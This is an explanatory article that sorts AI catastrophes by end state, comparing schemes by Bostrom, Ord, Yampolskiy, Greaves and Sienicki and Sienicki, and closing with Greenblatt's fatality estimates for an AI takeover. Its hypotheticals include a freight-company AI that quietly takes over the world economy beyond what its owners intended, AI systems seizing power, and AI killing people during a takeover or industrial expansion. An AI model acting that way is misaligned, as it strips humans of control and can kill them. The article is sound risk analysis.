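# Classifying AI catastrophes by end state: extinction, disempowerment, lock-in and suffering

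## What does it mean to classify an AI catastrophe by its end state?

Classifying an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe by its end state means sorting it only by the condition in which it leaves the world, regardless of how it happened. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and found that they may use the same word for different problems or different words for the same problem. Part of the confusion arises because many lists name some disasters for how they happen and others for what the world is like afterwards.

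An **end state** is the lasting condition of the world after a catastrophe, whatever caused it. If a terrorist released an engineered virus that killed everyone, the end state would be that no humans remain alive, not that the virus was released. A **pathway** is the chain of causes that leads from the development of AI to an end state, and a **mechanism** is one step in that chain, which a safeguard might block. **Severity** is the amount of harm, measured in deaths or money, for example.

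Writers on AI risk use "severity" loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths. At the top of their scale, Grey and Segerie call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, whatever the number of people affected. Their scale therefore combines the amount of harm with its permanence. It is clearer to use "severity" only for the amount and to treat permanence separately.

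### One story, sorted four ways

Suppose that a freight company gives an AI system control of its routes and prices, then of its purchasing, hiring and investment. The directors instruct it to increase profits. It buys warehouses and ports, then power stations, then the banks that lend to its competitors, and each time the directors widen its authority because the last purchase raised profits. Twenty years later, the system runs most of the world's production. Nobody has died as a result. People live well on the income it pays them and still vote, but no election, strike or court order changes what it does, and switching it off would stop food deliveries within a week. Nobody can see how to take back control of the economy, and people never regain it.

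| Sorted by | Label for the story | What a reader learns | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | No person set out to take power from everyone else | Whether anyone died, and whether the damage is permanent |
| Actor | An AI system, with a company behind it | Whose decisions needed limits | What those decisions led to |
| Mechanism | A badly chosen goal, growing delegation, dependence | Where a safeguard could have broken the chain | How far things would go without one |
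| End state | Disempowerment | Humans survive, with no influence and no way to regain it | Who did it, how fast, and what would have prevented it |

Whether a catastrophe counts as intentional can depend on whose expectations are considered. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public guide to the repository, counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The directors expected profits, but if the system had worked out that owning the banks would protect those profits, then control was an expected outcome for the system and the catastrophe would count as intentional. Chin leaves intent open for a sudden loss of control, because an AI system needs only the competence to carry out its plans, and classifies a gradual loss of control as unintentional. The distinction still has practical value, since Chin recommends measures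 such as checks on who the customers are to prevent deliberate misuse, and analysis of past failures and better accountability to prevent accidents.

Sorting by actor is similarly difficult, because the system made the purchases but the directors signed each extension of its authority. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale AI risks by accountability, first asking whether any unified group is answerable for the technology. The same ending would fall under "bigger than expected" if the freight company built the system itself and expected no great effect on society, but under "diffusion of responsibility" if a diffuse collection of firms built it and no one of them was accountable.

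A single mechanism never fully explains a pathway, because any pathway can be divided into many mechanisms. One of them here is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues a goal its owners didn't intend. They asked for profit, but they wanted a thriving company in a world they still had a say in. Another is the slow growth of dependence. Each suggests its own remedy, such as a limit on what the system may buy, or warehouses that people can still run by hand. Chin breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. The word "disempowerment" describes only the consequence, while the full chain also helps show where to intervene. Because most people want AI with general capabilities, Chin concludes that much of the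 protective work has to come later in the chain.

That word would apply equally well if a military AI system had seized every government in a weekend. A single end state can be reached by very different pathways, which can then be classified further. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers one outcome, the killing of all or almost all humans, and divides the routes to it into five groups: killing intended by a state, by an institution, by an individual or by the AI itself, and killing that was unintentional.

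Schemes that start from causes do the opposite and spread a single ending over several headings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, and the freight company's story could reasonably go under either. A scheme is **pathway-first** if its top-level categories are causes and **outcome-first** if they are end states.

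### Why "existential" is wider than "extinction"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically ruin its "potential for desirable future development". An **existential catastrophe** is the event itself, which permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is one such catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the general case as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and in an interview with Andy Fitch he gave two examples in which people survive. In one, a disaster damages the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild civilisation and remain foragers. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the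 world and nobody can ever escape it.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that people need a concept broader than extinction, because those who worry about extinction worry at least as much about other outcomes that seem similarly bad. She has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for this broader idea. Extinction itself is a catastrophe only if it comes too early. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an end of that sort after billions of good years would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

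The wider concept contains a value judgement. One can establish that no humans are alive without any theory of what is good, but establishing that humanity has lost most of its potential requires a view of what that potential was worth. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues in steps that AI might permanently disempower nearly all humans, then adds, as a separate premise, that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader could accept every earlier step and reject that premise, for instance out of optimism about the kind of future that the AI systems would create. Most writers on the subject agree that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but this is a value judgement added to the description of the outcome.

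### Permanence

An end state must have **permanence**, which means that no realistic way back remains. The freight company's story would fail this test if some farms and power stations had stayed outside the system's reach, and in the twenty-fifth year a group of governments had used them to feed people while engineers took the system apart. For those twenty-five years, life would have looked the same as in the original story, with comfortable households and elections that changed nothing. But it would have been a very large monopoly that was eventually broken up, rather than an end state, because people still had a way to recover.

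It follows that nobody can identify an end state just by looking at the world at one moment. In Greaves's example "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows. For the first twenty-nine years, the regime would look the same to a person living under it as a dictatorship that lacked this technology and fell after thirty. Greaves is inclined to date the catastrophe to the takeover and to treat the later discovery that there is no way out only as evidence of it.

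Any claim that the world has reached an end state therefore includes a forecast, and the forecast needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on this. That a society has failed to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and a low estimated chance of recovery is still a chance. To claim permanence, one has to explain why the routes back would stay closed. They also separate the two ways of arriving at a permanent loss. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, let E be any of three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, disempowerment), and let Q be the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

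P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

This breakdown organizes the risk without estimating it, but invented numbers show its use. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and humanity would avoid a permanent loss in nine out of ten such cases, the first term is 1%. If there is also a 3% chance that people gradually lose all influence without a catastrophe, the total is 4%, and a planner who prepared only for disasters would miss three quarters of the risk. Food reserves and spare infrastructure raise Q and so shrink the first term, but they may not reduce the second.

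The severity of a catastrophe does not determine whether it is permanent. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much greater one between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors of the lesser war could have descendants for all that time. At today's population, the lesser war would leave about 80 million people. If they rebuilt within a thousand years and went on to flourish, the war would be by far the most severe event in history, but not an existential catastrophe. The freight company's world involves no deaths, yet it is an existential catastrophe if one accepts Carlsmith's extra premise. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly contrast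 healthy populations that have no power with mass death from which recovery is possible, and conclude that mortality alone cannot measure existential severity.

The classification does not require readers to rank the comfortable world below the one with eight billion dead, a ranking some will find perverse. They can accept that the two worlds differ in kind and still think the deaths are worse. The ranking depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not exist yet, and Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad even extinction is on "person-affecting" views, where what matters is, roughly, how things go for particular people.

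### The four end states and the uses of sorting

Four end states recur in writing about AI.

- **Extinction**: no living humans remain.
- **Disempowerment**: surviving humans permanently lose meaningful influence over the future, and any realistic way to regain it.
- **Lock-in**: particular values, rulers or institutions become so entrenched that they last for a very long time or for good.
- **Astronomical suffering**: the future contains suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far; the risk of this goes by the name of **s-risk**.

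The end states overlap, since a regime that nobody can ever remove has also disempowered almost everyone who lives under it. Ord, like Sienicki and Sienicki, also lists a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover.

Critch and Russell say that a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting AI disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number, their example, covers every case but does neither. End states do fairly well at revealing risks. Safety engineers often work with a fault tree, which has the condition to avoid at its root and branches out into the ways of reaching it, and an end state makes a natural root. Someone who works backwards from "humans alive but powerless" will eventually arrive at something like the freight company, which someone who starts from terrorists and faulty software may miss.

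Estimating a risk's probability also requires an end state or something equally definite, such as "no humans are alive in 2100", because "an AI catastrophe" is too vague. For ranking risks, the important feature is permanence. Humanity has mostly learned to manage its technologies by trial and error, as Ord told Fitch, but it could not recover from an existential catastrophe and try again. This is a reason to act against such risks in advance, even when smaller harms are more certain.

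The end state gives little help in assigning responsibility for prevention. Grey and Segerie sort by cause to find the points at which someone could intervene. No single causal axis works for every catastrophe, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses separate axes for each class of crisis. For a concentration of power, the axes are whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the actor had authority to use the AI in that way, and whether a human approved the decisive action. For a loss of control, they are how widely the capability has spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Intent, which matters a good deal in judging a coup, is not on the second list. In the freight company's case, a regulator would want to know which directors kept extending the system's authority and which officials approved the purchase of the banks.

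## How have the main schemes divided up the bad futures?

The main schemes sort catastrophes by different features of the world left afterwards. Bostrom sorted them by how far technology gets, Ord by what can no longer change, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy by how people fare, and Sienicki and Sienicki by survival, civilisation and power together. One scheme may therefore leave out a future that another counts as a catastrophe.

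### How far civilisation gets

The earliest of these schemes, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), starts from a grid that classifies harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Terminal harms include more than death. A life sentence counts, for example, because it ends any chance of the life the prisoner wanted, so the grid included catastrophes with survivors from the start.

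Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. The dividing line is "posthumanity", a stage at which people or their successors have used technology to far exceed present human capacities.

- **Bang**: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- **Crunch**: human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shriek**: posthumanity arrives, but in a form that covers only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
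- **Whimper**: a posthuman civilisation arises, then evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or almost vanished.

An AI catastrophe could fall under any of the four. In Bostrom's example of a bang, people ask a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. His shrieks include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals in a posthuman world, and a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. He lists world government under both crunches and shrieks. It would be a crunch if a religious or ecological movement used advanced surveillance to stop technological progress for good, and here Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.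 An intolerant regime that let technology advance but allowed very little of the good it could do would be a shriek. None of the whimpers is specifically about AI, but they include the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, which could take place among machines.

The same cause therefore falls into different classes depending on its result, as expected in a scheme that classifies by outcome. But Bostrom's definitions also depend on speed, which is part of the pathway. Suppose that AI systems slowly took over the land and energy that people need, and that when the last human died three centuries later, no posthuman civilisation had arisen. This extinction would be too slow to be a bang, nor would it be a whimper, which requires a posthuman civilisation to arise first.

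Another difficulty, which Bostrom acknowledged but left open, is that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Many people, for example, would like to reach the posthuman world themselves. If that wish carries enough weight, even a smooth transition eighty years from now is an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today will have died by then.

In 2013 Bostrom replaced the four classes with new ones, defined more cleanly by their relation to "technological maturity", meaning close to the highest feasible levels of economic productivity and control over nature. In **human extinction**, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In **permanent stagnation**, it survives but never reaches it. In **flawed realisation**, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that only a small part of the possible value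 can ever come about and nobody can feasibly put this right. In **subsequent ruination**, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Speed no longer matters, so the new classes cover the three-century extinction.

Permanent stagnation has three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation permanently loses most of its present capabilities. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, for instance because a stable global regime blocks new technology. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers forever. Bostrom doubts that this cycle could last, because its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation each time, too weak to kill everyone, and impossible for survivors to learn to prevent. AI could contribute to stagnation by making a technology-blocking regime impossible to overthrow, or by helping to start a war from which industry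 never recovers.

Most AI takeovers, however, would count as flawed realisation, because a system able to seize the world would probably go on to develop technology. Bostrom calls one form of this an unconsummated realisation. His example is a rich and capable world in which machines have replaced biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so nobody can enjoy it. The other form is an ephemeral realisation, which begins well but is bound to decay, for instance through harmful competition among a large population of machine intelligences. In 2002 he classed the erosion of values by competition as a whimper, but it now counts as flawed realisation if the initial arrangements made the decay inevitable.

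Subsequent ruination has little to do with AI as people discuss it today. Bostrom thinks its main source might be hostile aliens, or whoever runs our world if it is a computer simulation. He sees no practical need to worry about it, since people today can influence what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches that stage in good condition.

His definition of "humanity" unexpectedly changes how some AI catastrophes are classified. He means intelligent life that began on Earth, not just the species *Homo sapiens*, because descendants who changed themselves beyond recognition would not necessarily be a catastrophe, and a permanent ban on such change might be one. Suppose that an AI system kills every human being and then builds a mature civilisation of unconscious machines. Read literally, the definition implies that humanity has survived, since the machines are intelligent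 and come from Earth. This future is still an existential catastrophe, but it belongs under flawed realisation, so a reader who looked only under "human extinction" for futures in which everybody dies would miss it.

Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, whereas flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a value judgement. Almost everyone would agree that a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology left unused, had failed to realise its potential. People would disagree more about a prosperous world ruled by a machine.

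### What can no longer change

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in, rather than by technological stage. A world that can never again contain humans is **extinction**, and a world that can never again contain civilisation is **unrecoverable collapse**. An **unrecoverable dystopia** is a world where civilisation remains, but in a terrible form that has little or no value and that it cannot escape. Ord uses "locked in" for the permanence of any of these outcomes, so the term covers extinction as well as tyranny.

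Collapse, previously one form of stagnation, becomes its own class. Plateauing now counts as a catastrophe only if life on the plateau is bad enough, or if it could have been enough better.

Ord then divides dystopias by how many of those living in them want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the three kinds in its entry on dystopia:

- An **undesired dystopia** is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them dares to stop first.
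- An **enforced dystopia** is one that some want and impose on others, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.
- A **desired dystopia** is one that most of its inhabitants want. People might hand over more and more work to AI agents or digital copies of minds until no conscious being remained, while these successors went on insisting that their lives were worth living.

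These divisions work well for human regimes and less well for AI. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from Ord's book published in Nautilus, warns that an AI system with a flawed copy of human values could bring about the shallowness of *Brave New World* or the disempowerment of "With Folded Hands", Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that people are allowed to do almost nothing. Ord calls even these something like best cases, because they assume the builders were at least trying to give the system human values.

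*Brave New World* is a desired dystopia, because most of its citizens are content. The world of "With Folded Hands" is an undesired dystopia if only the humans' wishes count, but an enforced one if the robots' wishes count too. The freight company's world could be desired or undesired, depending on whether the comfortable households like it, though they have lost the same power either way.

Whether a world counts as a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory, as the EA Forum entry explains. If everyone in the future lived as the most privileged people in the richest countries do today, most of us would call that a triumph. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, might call it a dystopia, because a world devoted to producing good experiences would contain enormously more well-being. Conversely, most moral theories would condemn the world of unconscious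 successors, but someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might not, since nobody there suffers.

### How people fare and what they can still do

Yampolskiy's much simpler scheme sorts futures by whether people are alive and, if so, what their lives are like. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he described **existential risk** as the risk that everyone is dead, **suffering risk** as the risk of conditions so bad that people wish they were dead, and **ikigai risk**, or i-risk, as the risk of losing meaning. He had given the same three classes earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*. He uses "existential" to mean only extinction, so a listener who knows the word from Bostrom or Ord could easily misunderstand him.

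The suffering class covers outcomes beyond "terminal" on Bostrom's scale of severity, which his grid left open. The presenter of the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018) asked what would lie there and suggested "hellish". Yampolskiy treats suffering risks as a separate class beside existential risk, whereas Grey and Segerie treat them as a special class of existential risk. Comparing two writers' figures for "existential risk" therefore requires checking whether each figure includes suffering.

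The third class is named after ikigai, a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish the feeling that life is worth living from the activities that produce it. AI threatens the activities. It took over routine work first, and they expect it to take over writing, composing and design next. People could still do these things as hobbies, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy think spending months on a piece of music would be frustrating when a machine could write a better one in moments. They suggest suicide, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as rough indicators of the damage.

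Loss of meaning is doubtful as an end state because nothing in its definition makes it permanent. Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose a remedy in which AI creates virtual worlds where doctors treat simulated patients and keen linguists learn languages that nobody has spoken before. By 2026 Yampolskiy sounded fairly relaxed about the problem, telling The Great Simplification that retired people already live without work and that he did not expect boredom. Anyone who classifies loss of meaning as an end state would have to explain why people could never find new purposes.

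Yampolskiy's classes also leave out power. His interviewer, Nate Hagens, suggested that if companies learned to control a superintelligence, a couple of humans would control everything. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control one, replied that the result "could be quite nice for you". That answer is reasonable if we only ask how people fare. But by that standard, the freight company's world isn't a catastrophe either, as long as people there have enough to do.

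Sienicki and Sienicki describe a world along three dimensions: whether humans survive biologically, how much civilisational capacity remains, and how much meaningful agency people have. Permanent failure on the first is **human extinction**, on the second **irreversible civilisational collapse**, and on the third **permanent human disempowerment**. These endpoints can overlap, unlike Bostrom's 2013 classes, which exclude one another. For example, the survivors of a war might lose both their industry and any say over the machines that remained.

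The survival dimension concerns *Homo sapiens*, so in this scheme the unconscious machines that kill everyone have caused extinction. The paper accepts that human descendants or other successors might in principle carry on what was valuable about humanity, but it classifies extinction as existential on the assumption that, in the scenarios it studies, extinction would end those prospects too. Civilisational capacity covers organisation, technology, the economy and institutions. Recovery means regaining enough capacity for a viable human future, not necessarily rebuilding the institutions of 2026. Agency means that people can, in practice, shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They need not supervise every machine. The paper represents agency as a number between 0 and 1 on an explicitly uncalibrated scale, and leaves open how influence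 is distributed among people.

None of the three dimensions measures happiness. A capable, self-governing human civilisation that kept billions of artificial minds in torment would score well on all three, although it would clearly fit Yampolskiy's second class.

### What a definition must assume

All these schemes rest on some idea of what makes a future bad enough to include, and Greaves examines the candidates. Extinction is the easiest to state, and she refines it to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, machines that feel nothing would not count as survivors because they are not sentient. She allows one exception, in which unconscious AI systems take over and humanity dies out, but the systems go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. That takeover might not be an existential catastrophe.

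A definition based on extinction leaves out the two futures with survivors that Ord described to Fitch, one in which people live permanently as foragers and one in which they live under an inescapable world tyranny. Greaves lists both and adds a third possibility, that extreme climate change might permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. She also notes that people who doubt whether extinction would be bad may still want a term that covers the world tyranny.

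Most writers therefore define existential catastrophe by lost potential, but potential is hard to define. One definition is the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this with a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. A wonderful future is still possible, so on this definition no potential has been lost, which cannot be right. Another definition is the future one would expect if humanity acted as well as it could. That fails too, because the trouble with a permanent dictatorship is that humanity will not act as well as it could. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

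On her account an event C is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Let V be the value of the future, X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α the fraction that counts as large. Leaving permanence aside, the test is

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)].

The word "if" refers to what the event would cause, not what news of it would reveal. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected value of the future is 100, that extinction would reduce it to 0, and that AI rule over surviving humans would reduce it to 30. AI rule would then destroy 70% as much expected value as extinction, so it would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. Greaves considers both thresholds reasonable.

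Anyone who applies the test needs a theory of what is valuable, a set of probabilities and a threshold, and must also assume that extinction would be extremely bad. If someone thinks extinction would make little difference, the right-hand side is close to zero, and quite small setbacks would count as existential catastrophes. They would need another benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

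She requires permanence because of an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and life goes on as before from 2200. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but her definition excludes the case because the loss isn't permanent, although it is plainly a suffering risk by Yampolskiy's standard. She is less strict about permanence than Sienicki and Sienicki. She counts the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling as a catastrophe from the day it takes over, whereas they would still count that 1% as a chance of recovery.

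Greaves makes part of the case for more descriptive classes. If people replace the evaluative words in a definition with a description of the cases they think matter most, the definition focuses attention and is easier to apply. But their choice of cases reflects their own values and beliefs about what is likely, so the description may leave out the future that someone with different values or beliefs fears.

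### Five futures compared

The table shows where each scheme places five futures, in each of which the condition lasts. In the pleasant but stagnant world, people are healthy, comfortable and free to govern themselves, but technology stays near its present level until humanity dies out.

| Future | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Yampolskiy | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
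| Extinction | Bang, if sudden | Human extinction; flawed realisation if AI carries on a mature but nearly worthless civilisation | Extinction | Existential risk | Human extinction |
| AI rule over surviving humans | Shriek | Flawed realisation, if technology matures and little value results | Dystopia; the kind depends on who wants it | No class of its own; suffering risk if life is unbearable, i-risk if it is empty | Disempowerment |
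| Permanent human dictatorship | Crunch if it halts technology, shriek if it does not | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation, on the same condition | Enforced dystopia | No class of its own, as with AI rule | Disempowerment, unless the ruler's influence counts as humanity's |
| Collapse without recovery | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse | No class of its own | Irreversible civilisational collapse |
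| Pleasant but stagnant world | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Desired dystopia on some moral theories, otherwise no catastrophe | No class, unless people lose all purpose | No endpoint |

Collapse causes the least trouble. Only Yampolskiy's scheme has no place for it, since foragers can lead contented and purposeful lives.

The schemes use different criteria to classify the dictatorship. In Bostrom's scheme, the class depends on the dictator's policy towards technology, which might matter little to the people in the prisons. In Sienicki and Sienicki's, it depends on whether one person's control is enough for humanity to have influence over its future, which they leave unsettled. If it is enough, humanity has kept its influence, because the dictator is human. Most readers will reject that conclusion, but to do so they need a rule about how widely people must share power.

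The schemes are also hard to compare on AI rule, because only some of them require a value judgement. To count it as a bad future, the two Bostrom schemes and Ord's require a judgement that the resulting world has little value, which an optimist about the machines could reject. Classifying it as disempowerment requires only that people have permanently lost their influence. Whether that outcome is bad is judged afterwards, as in Carlsmith's argument, which makes it a separate premise.

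The schemes differ most sharply in how they classify the stagnant world. If its people voted in every generation to leave technology where it is, Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation would require him to count this as an existential catastrophe, however happy the voters were. He argues that such agreement can be mistaken. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it liked, everyone might choose the same one and still choose badly, because a future that looks like the best of all can be dismally flawed. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, would find living people, a working civilisation and voters who could change their minds at the next election.

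## Where is the line between extinction and disempowerment?

The line is whether any humans survive. If an AI system takes over the world and kills everybody, the end state is extinction. If it leaves ten million people in comfortable towns and never again lets them decide anything important, the end state is disempowerment.

Some writers count extinction as a kind of disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and gives extinction as an example. On the narrower usage, only survivors count as disempowered. Suppose AI systems are certain to take all power from humans permanently, with a one in four chance that everyone dies. The chance of disempowerment is then 100% in Dung's sense and 75% in the narrower one.

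### Who counts as a living human?

A hundred survivors in a bunker would prevent extinction, at least for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the loss of a population's ability to reproduce. If an engineered disease left a million people alive but sterile, humanity would not yet be extinct, and its survival would depend on whether those people could restore their fertility with the remaining technology. If they could not, the end state would be extinction, even though the last person might live another ninety years.

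Uploads, which are digital copies of people's minds that run on computers, are harder to classify. If everyone became an upload, no member of *Homo sapiens* would remain, so Sienicki and Sienicki's biological definition would count this as extinction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a different definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He doesn't count being uploaded as a death if the person agreed to it, or would be fine with it on reflection, so humanity could survive without biological bodies. He does count some changes to living people as deaths, for example if an AI system rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of the system, so humanity could go extinct even if everyone's body stayed healthy.

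Consent is a difficult test to apply. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader imagined an AI system that lets people choose between dying, living at some fixed standard, and uploading to live perhaps a thousand times better. The reader expected most people to upload, but called this ambiguous consent at best. Another pointed out that an AI system might store the uploads without ever running them. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever restarts is dead, but he thought that running some would take so few resources that almost any reason to do so would be enough.

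People might also choose to be replaced. Greenblatt does not call it extinction if humans, properly informed, decide to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He is estimating what a takeover would do to people, so it makes sense that he excludes these cases and counts only deaths that a takeover causes within 300 years. In a classification by end state, however, consent is part of the pathway. If the last humans chose to have no children, no living humans would remain, so the end state would be extinction even if they had chosen well.

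Cases where successors carry on human values should be classified the same way. If machines that shared all our values outlived us, humanity would have continued in Bostrom's broad sense, but no living humans would remain. The end state would be extinction, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### How much influence, and whose?

Disempowerment is less sharply defined than extinction, because influence comes in degrees. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People have goals at different levels, and can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. In the freight company's world, where an AI system has bought up most of the economy, a family can still plan a holiday or raise children as it likes. But it has no say in what the economy produces or where civilisation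 is heading, and disempowerment concerns control at this higher level.

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep what it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. It could also lose those things through disruption that gives no AI system any control.

Chin and colleagues also summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. The freight company's customers are disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated, so a definition of disempowerment that required incapacitation would exclude their world.

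None of this gives a threshold for disempowerment. Almost nobody alive today has much individual influence over the long-term future, so disempowerment has to mean a collective loss of influence. A reasonable test is whether people acting together, through elections, strikes, markets or revolt, could still change the general direction of events. This test leaves "people" ambiguous because, as Chin and colleagues note, one group may control a situation that another has lost control of. If a few hundred owners directed all the AI systems, most of humanity would have lost its influence to other humans, which raises the separate question of lock-in.

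The loss must also be permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions that hand their work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Before the threshold, institutions can still find the resources to retrain people and rebuild their own capacity. Beyond it, rebuilding while competing with efficient AI systems would be so expensive that no institution could rationally attempt it. This standard is weaker than Sienicki and Sienicki's, because a determined society might still be able to do what would be irrational for each institution.

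Formal rights are poor evidence that people can regain control. The same work describes a public register where citizens can contest automated decisions and apparently have them reviewed. The auditors are AI systems and hardly any challenge succeeds, but the orderly procedure leads citizens to conclude that they still have a say.

### Why a takeover need not kill everyone

An **AI takeover** occurs when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies. Greenblatt's own definition is narrower because it excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their agreements, so the freight company might not count as a takeover.

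Greenblatt expects that if AI systems had effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion, since the AI systems might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But he estimates that moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would sacrifice well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems could eventually reach in space. A very slight motive to keep people alive could therefore be enough to prevent extinction, although it might not save the oceans.

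He suggests that the AI systems might have such a motive because they care a little about humans, or because someone else might reward them. That could be aliens they meet later, or partners in "acausal trade", a speculative kind of bargain in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive fails to protect people. The AI systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, they might be racing one another, or they might simply never get around to it. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is therefore

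0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%.

There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI systems have a much larger motive and would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. This possibility lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Greenblatt raises it slightly further because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

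People could also die in two other ways. First, AI systems might want to kill humans, or to do something to them that amounts to killing, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in their training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. Second, the takeover might be violent, since killing people could make it more likely to succeed, and failed attempts could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks the death toll from this violence could be most of humanity or almost nobody.

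| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 14% of people on average, from cases where some survive |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people on average, a figure that includes the extinction cases |

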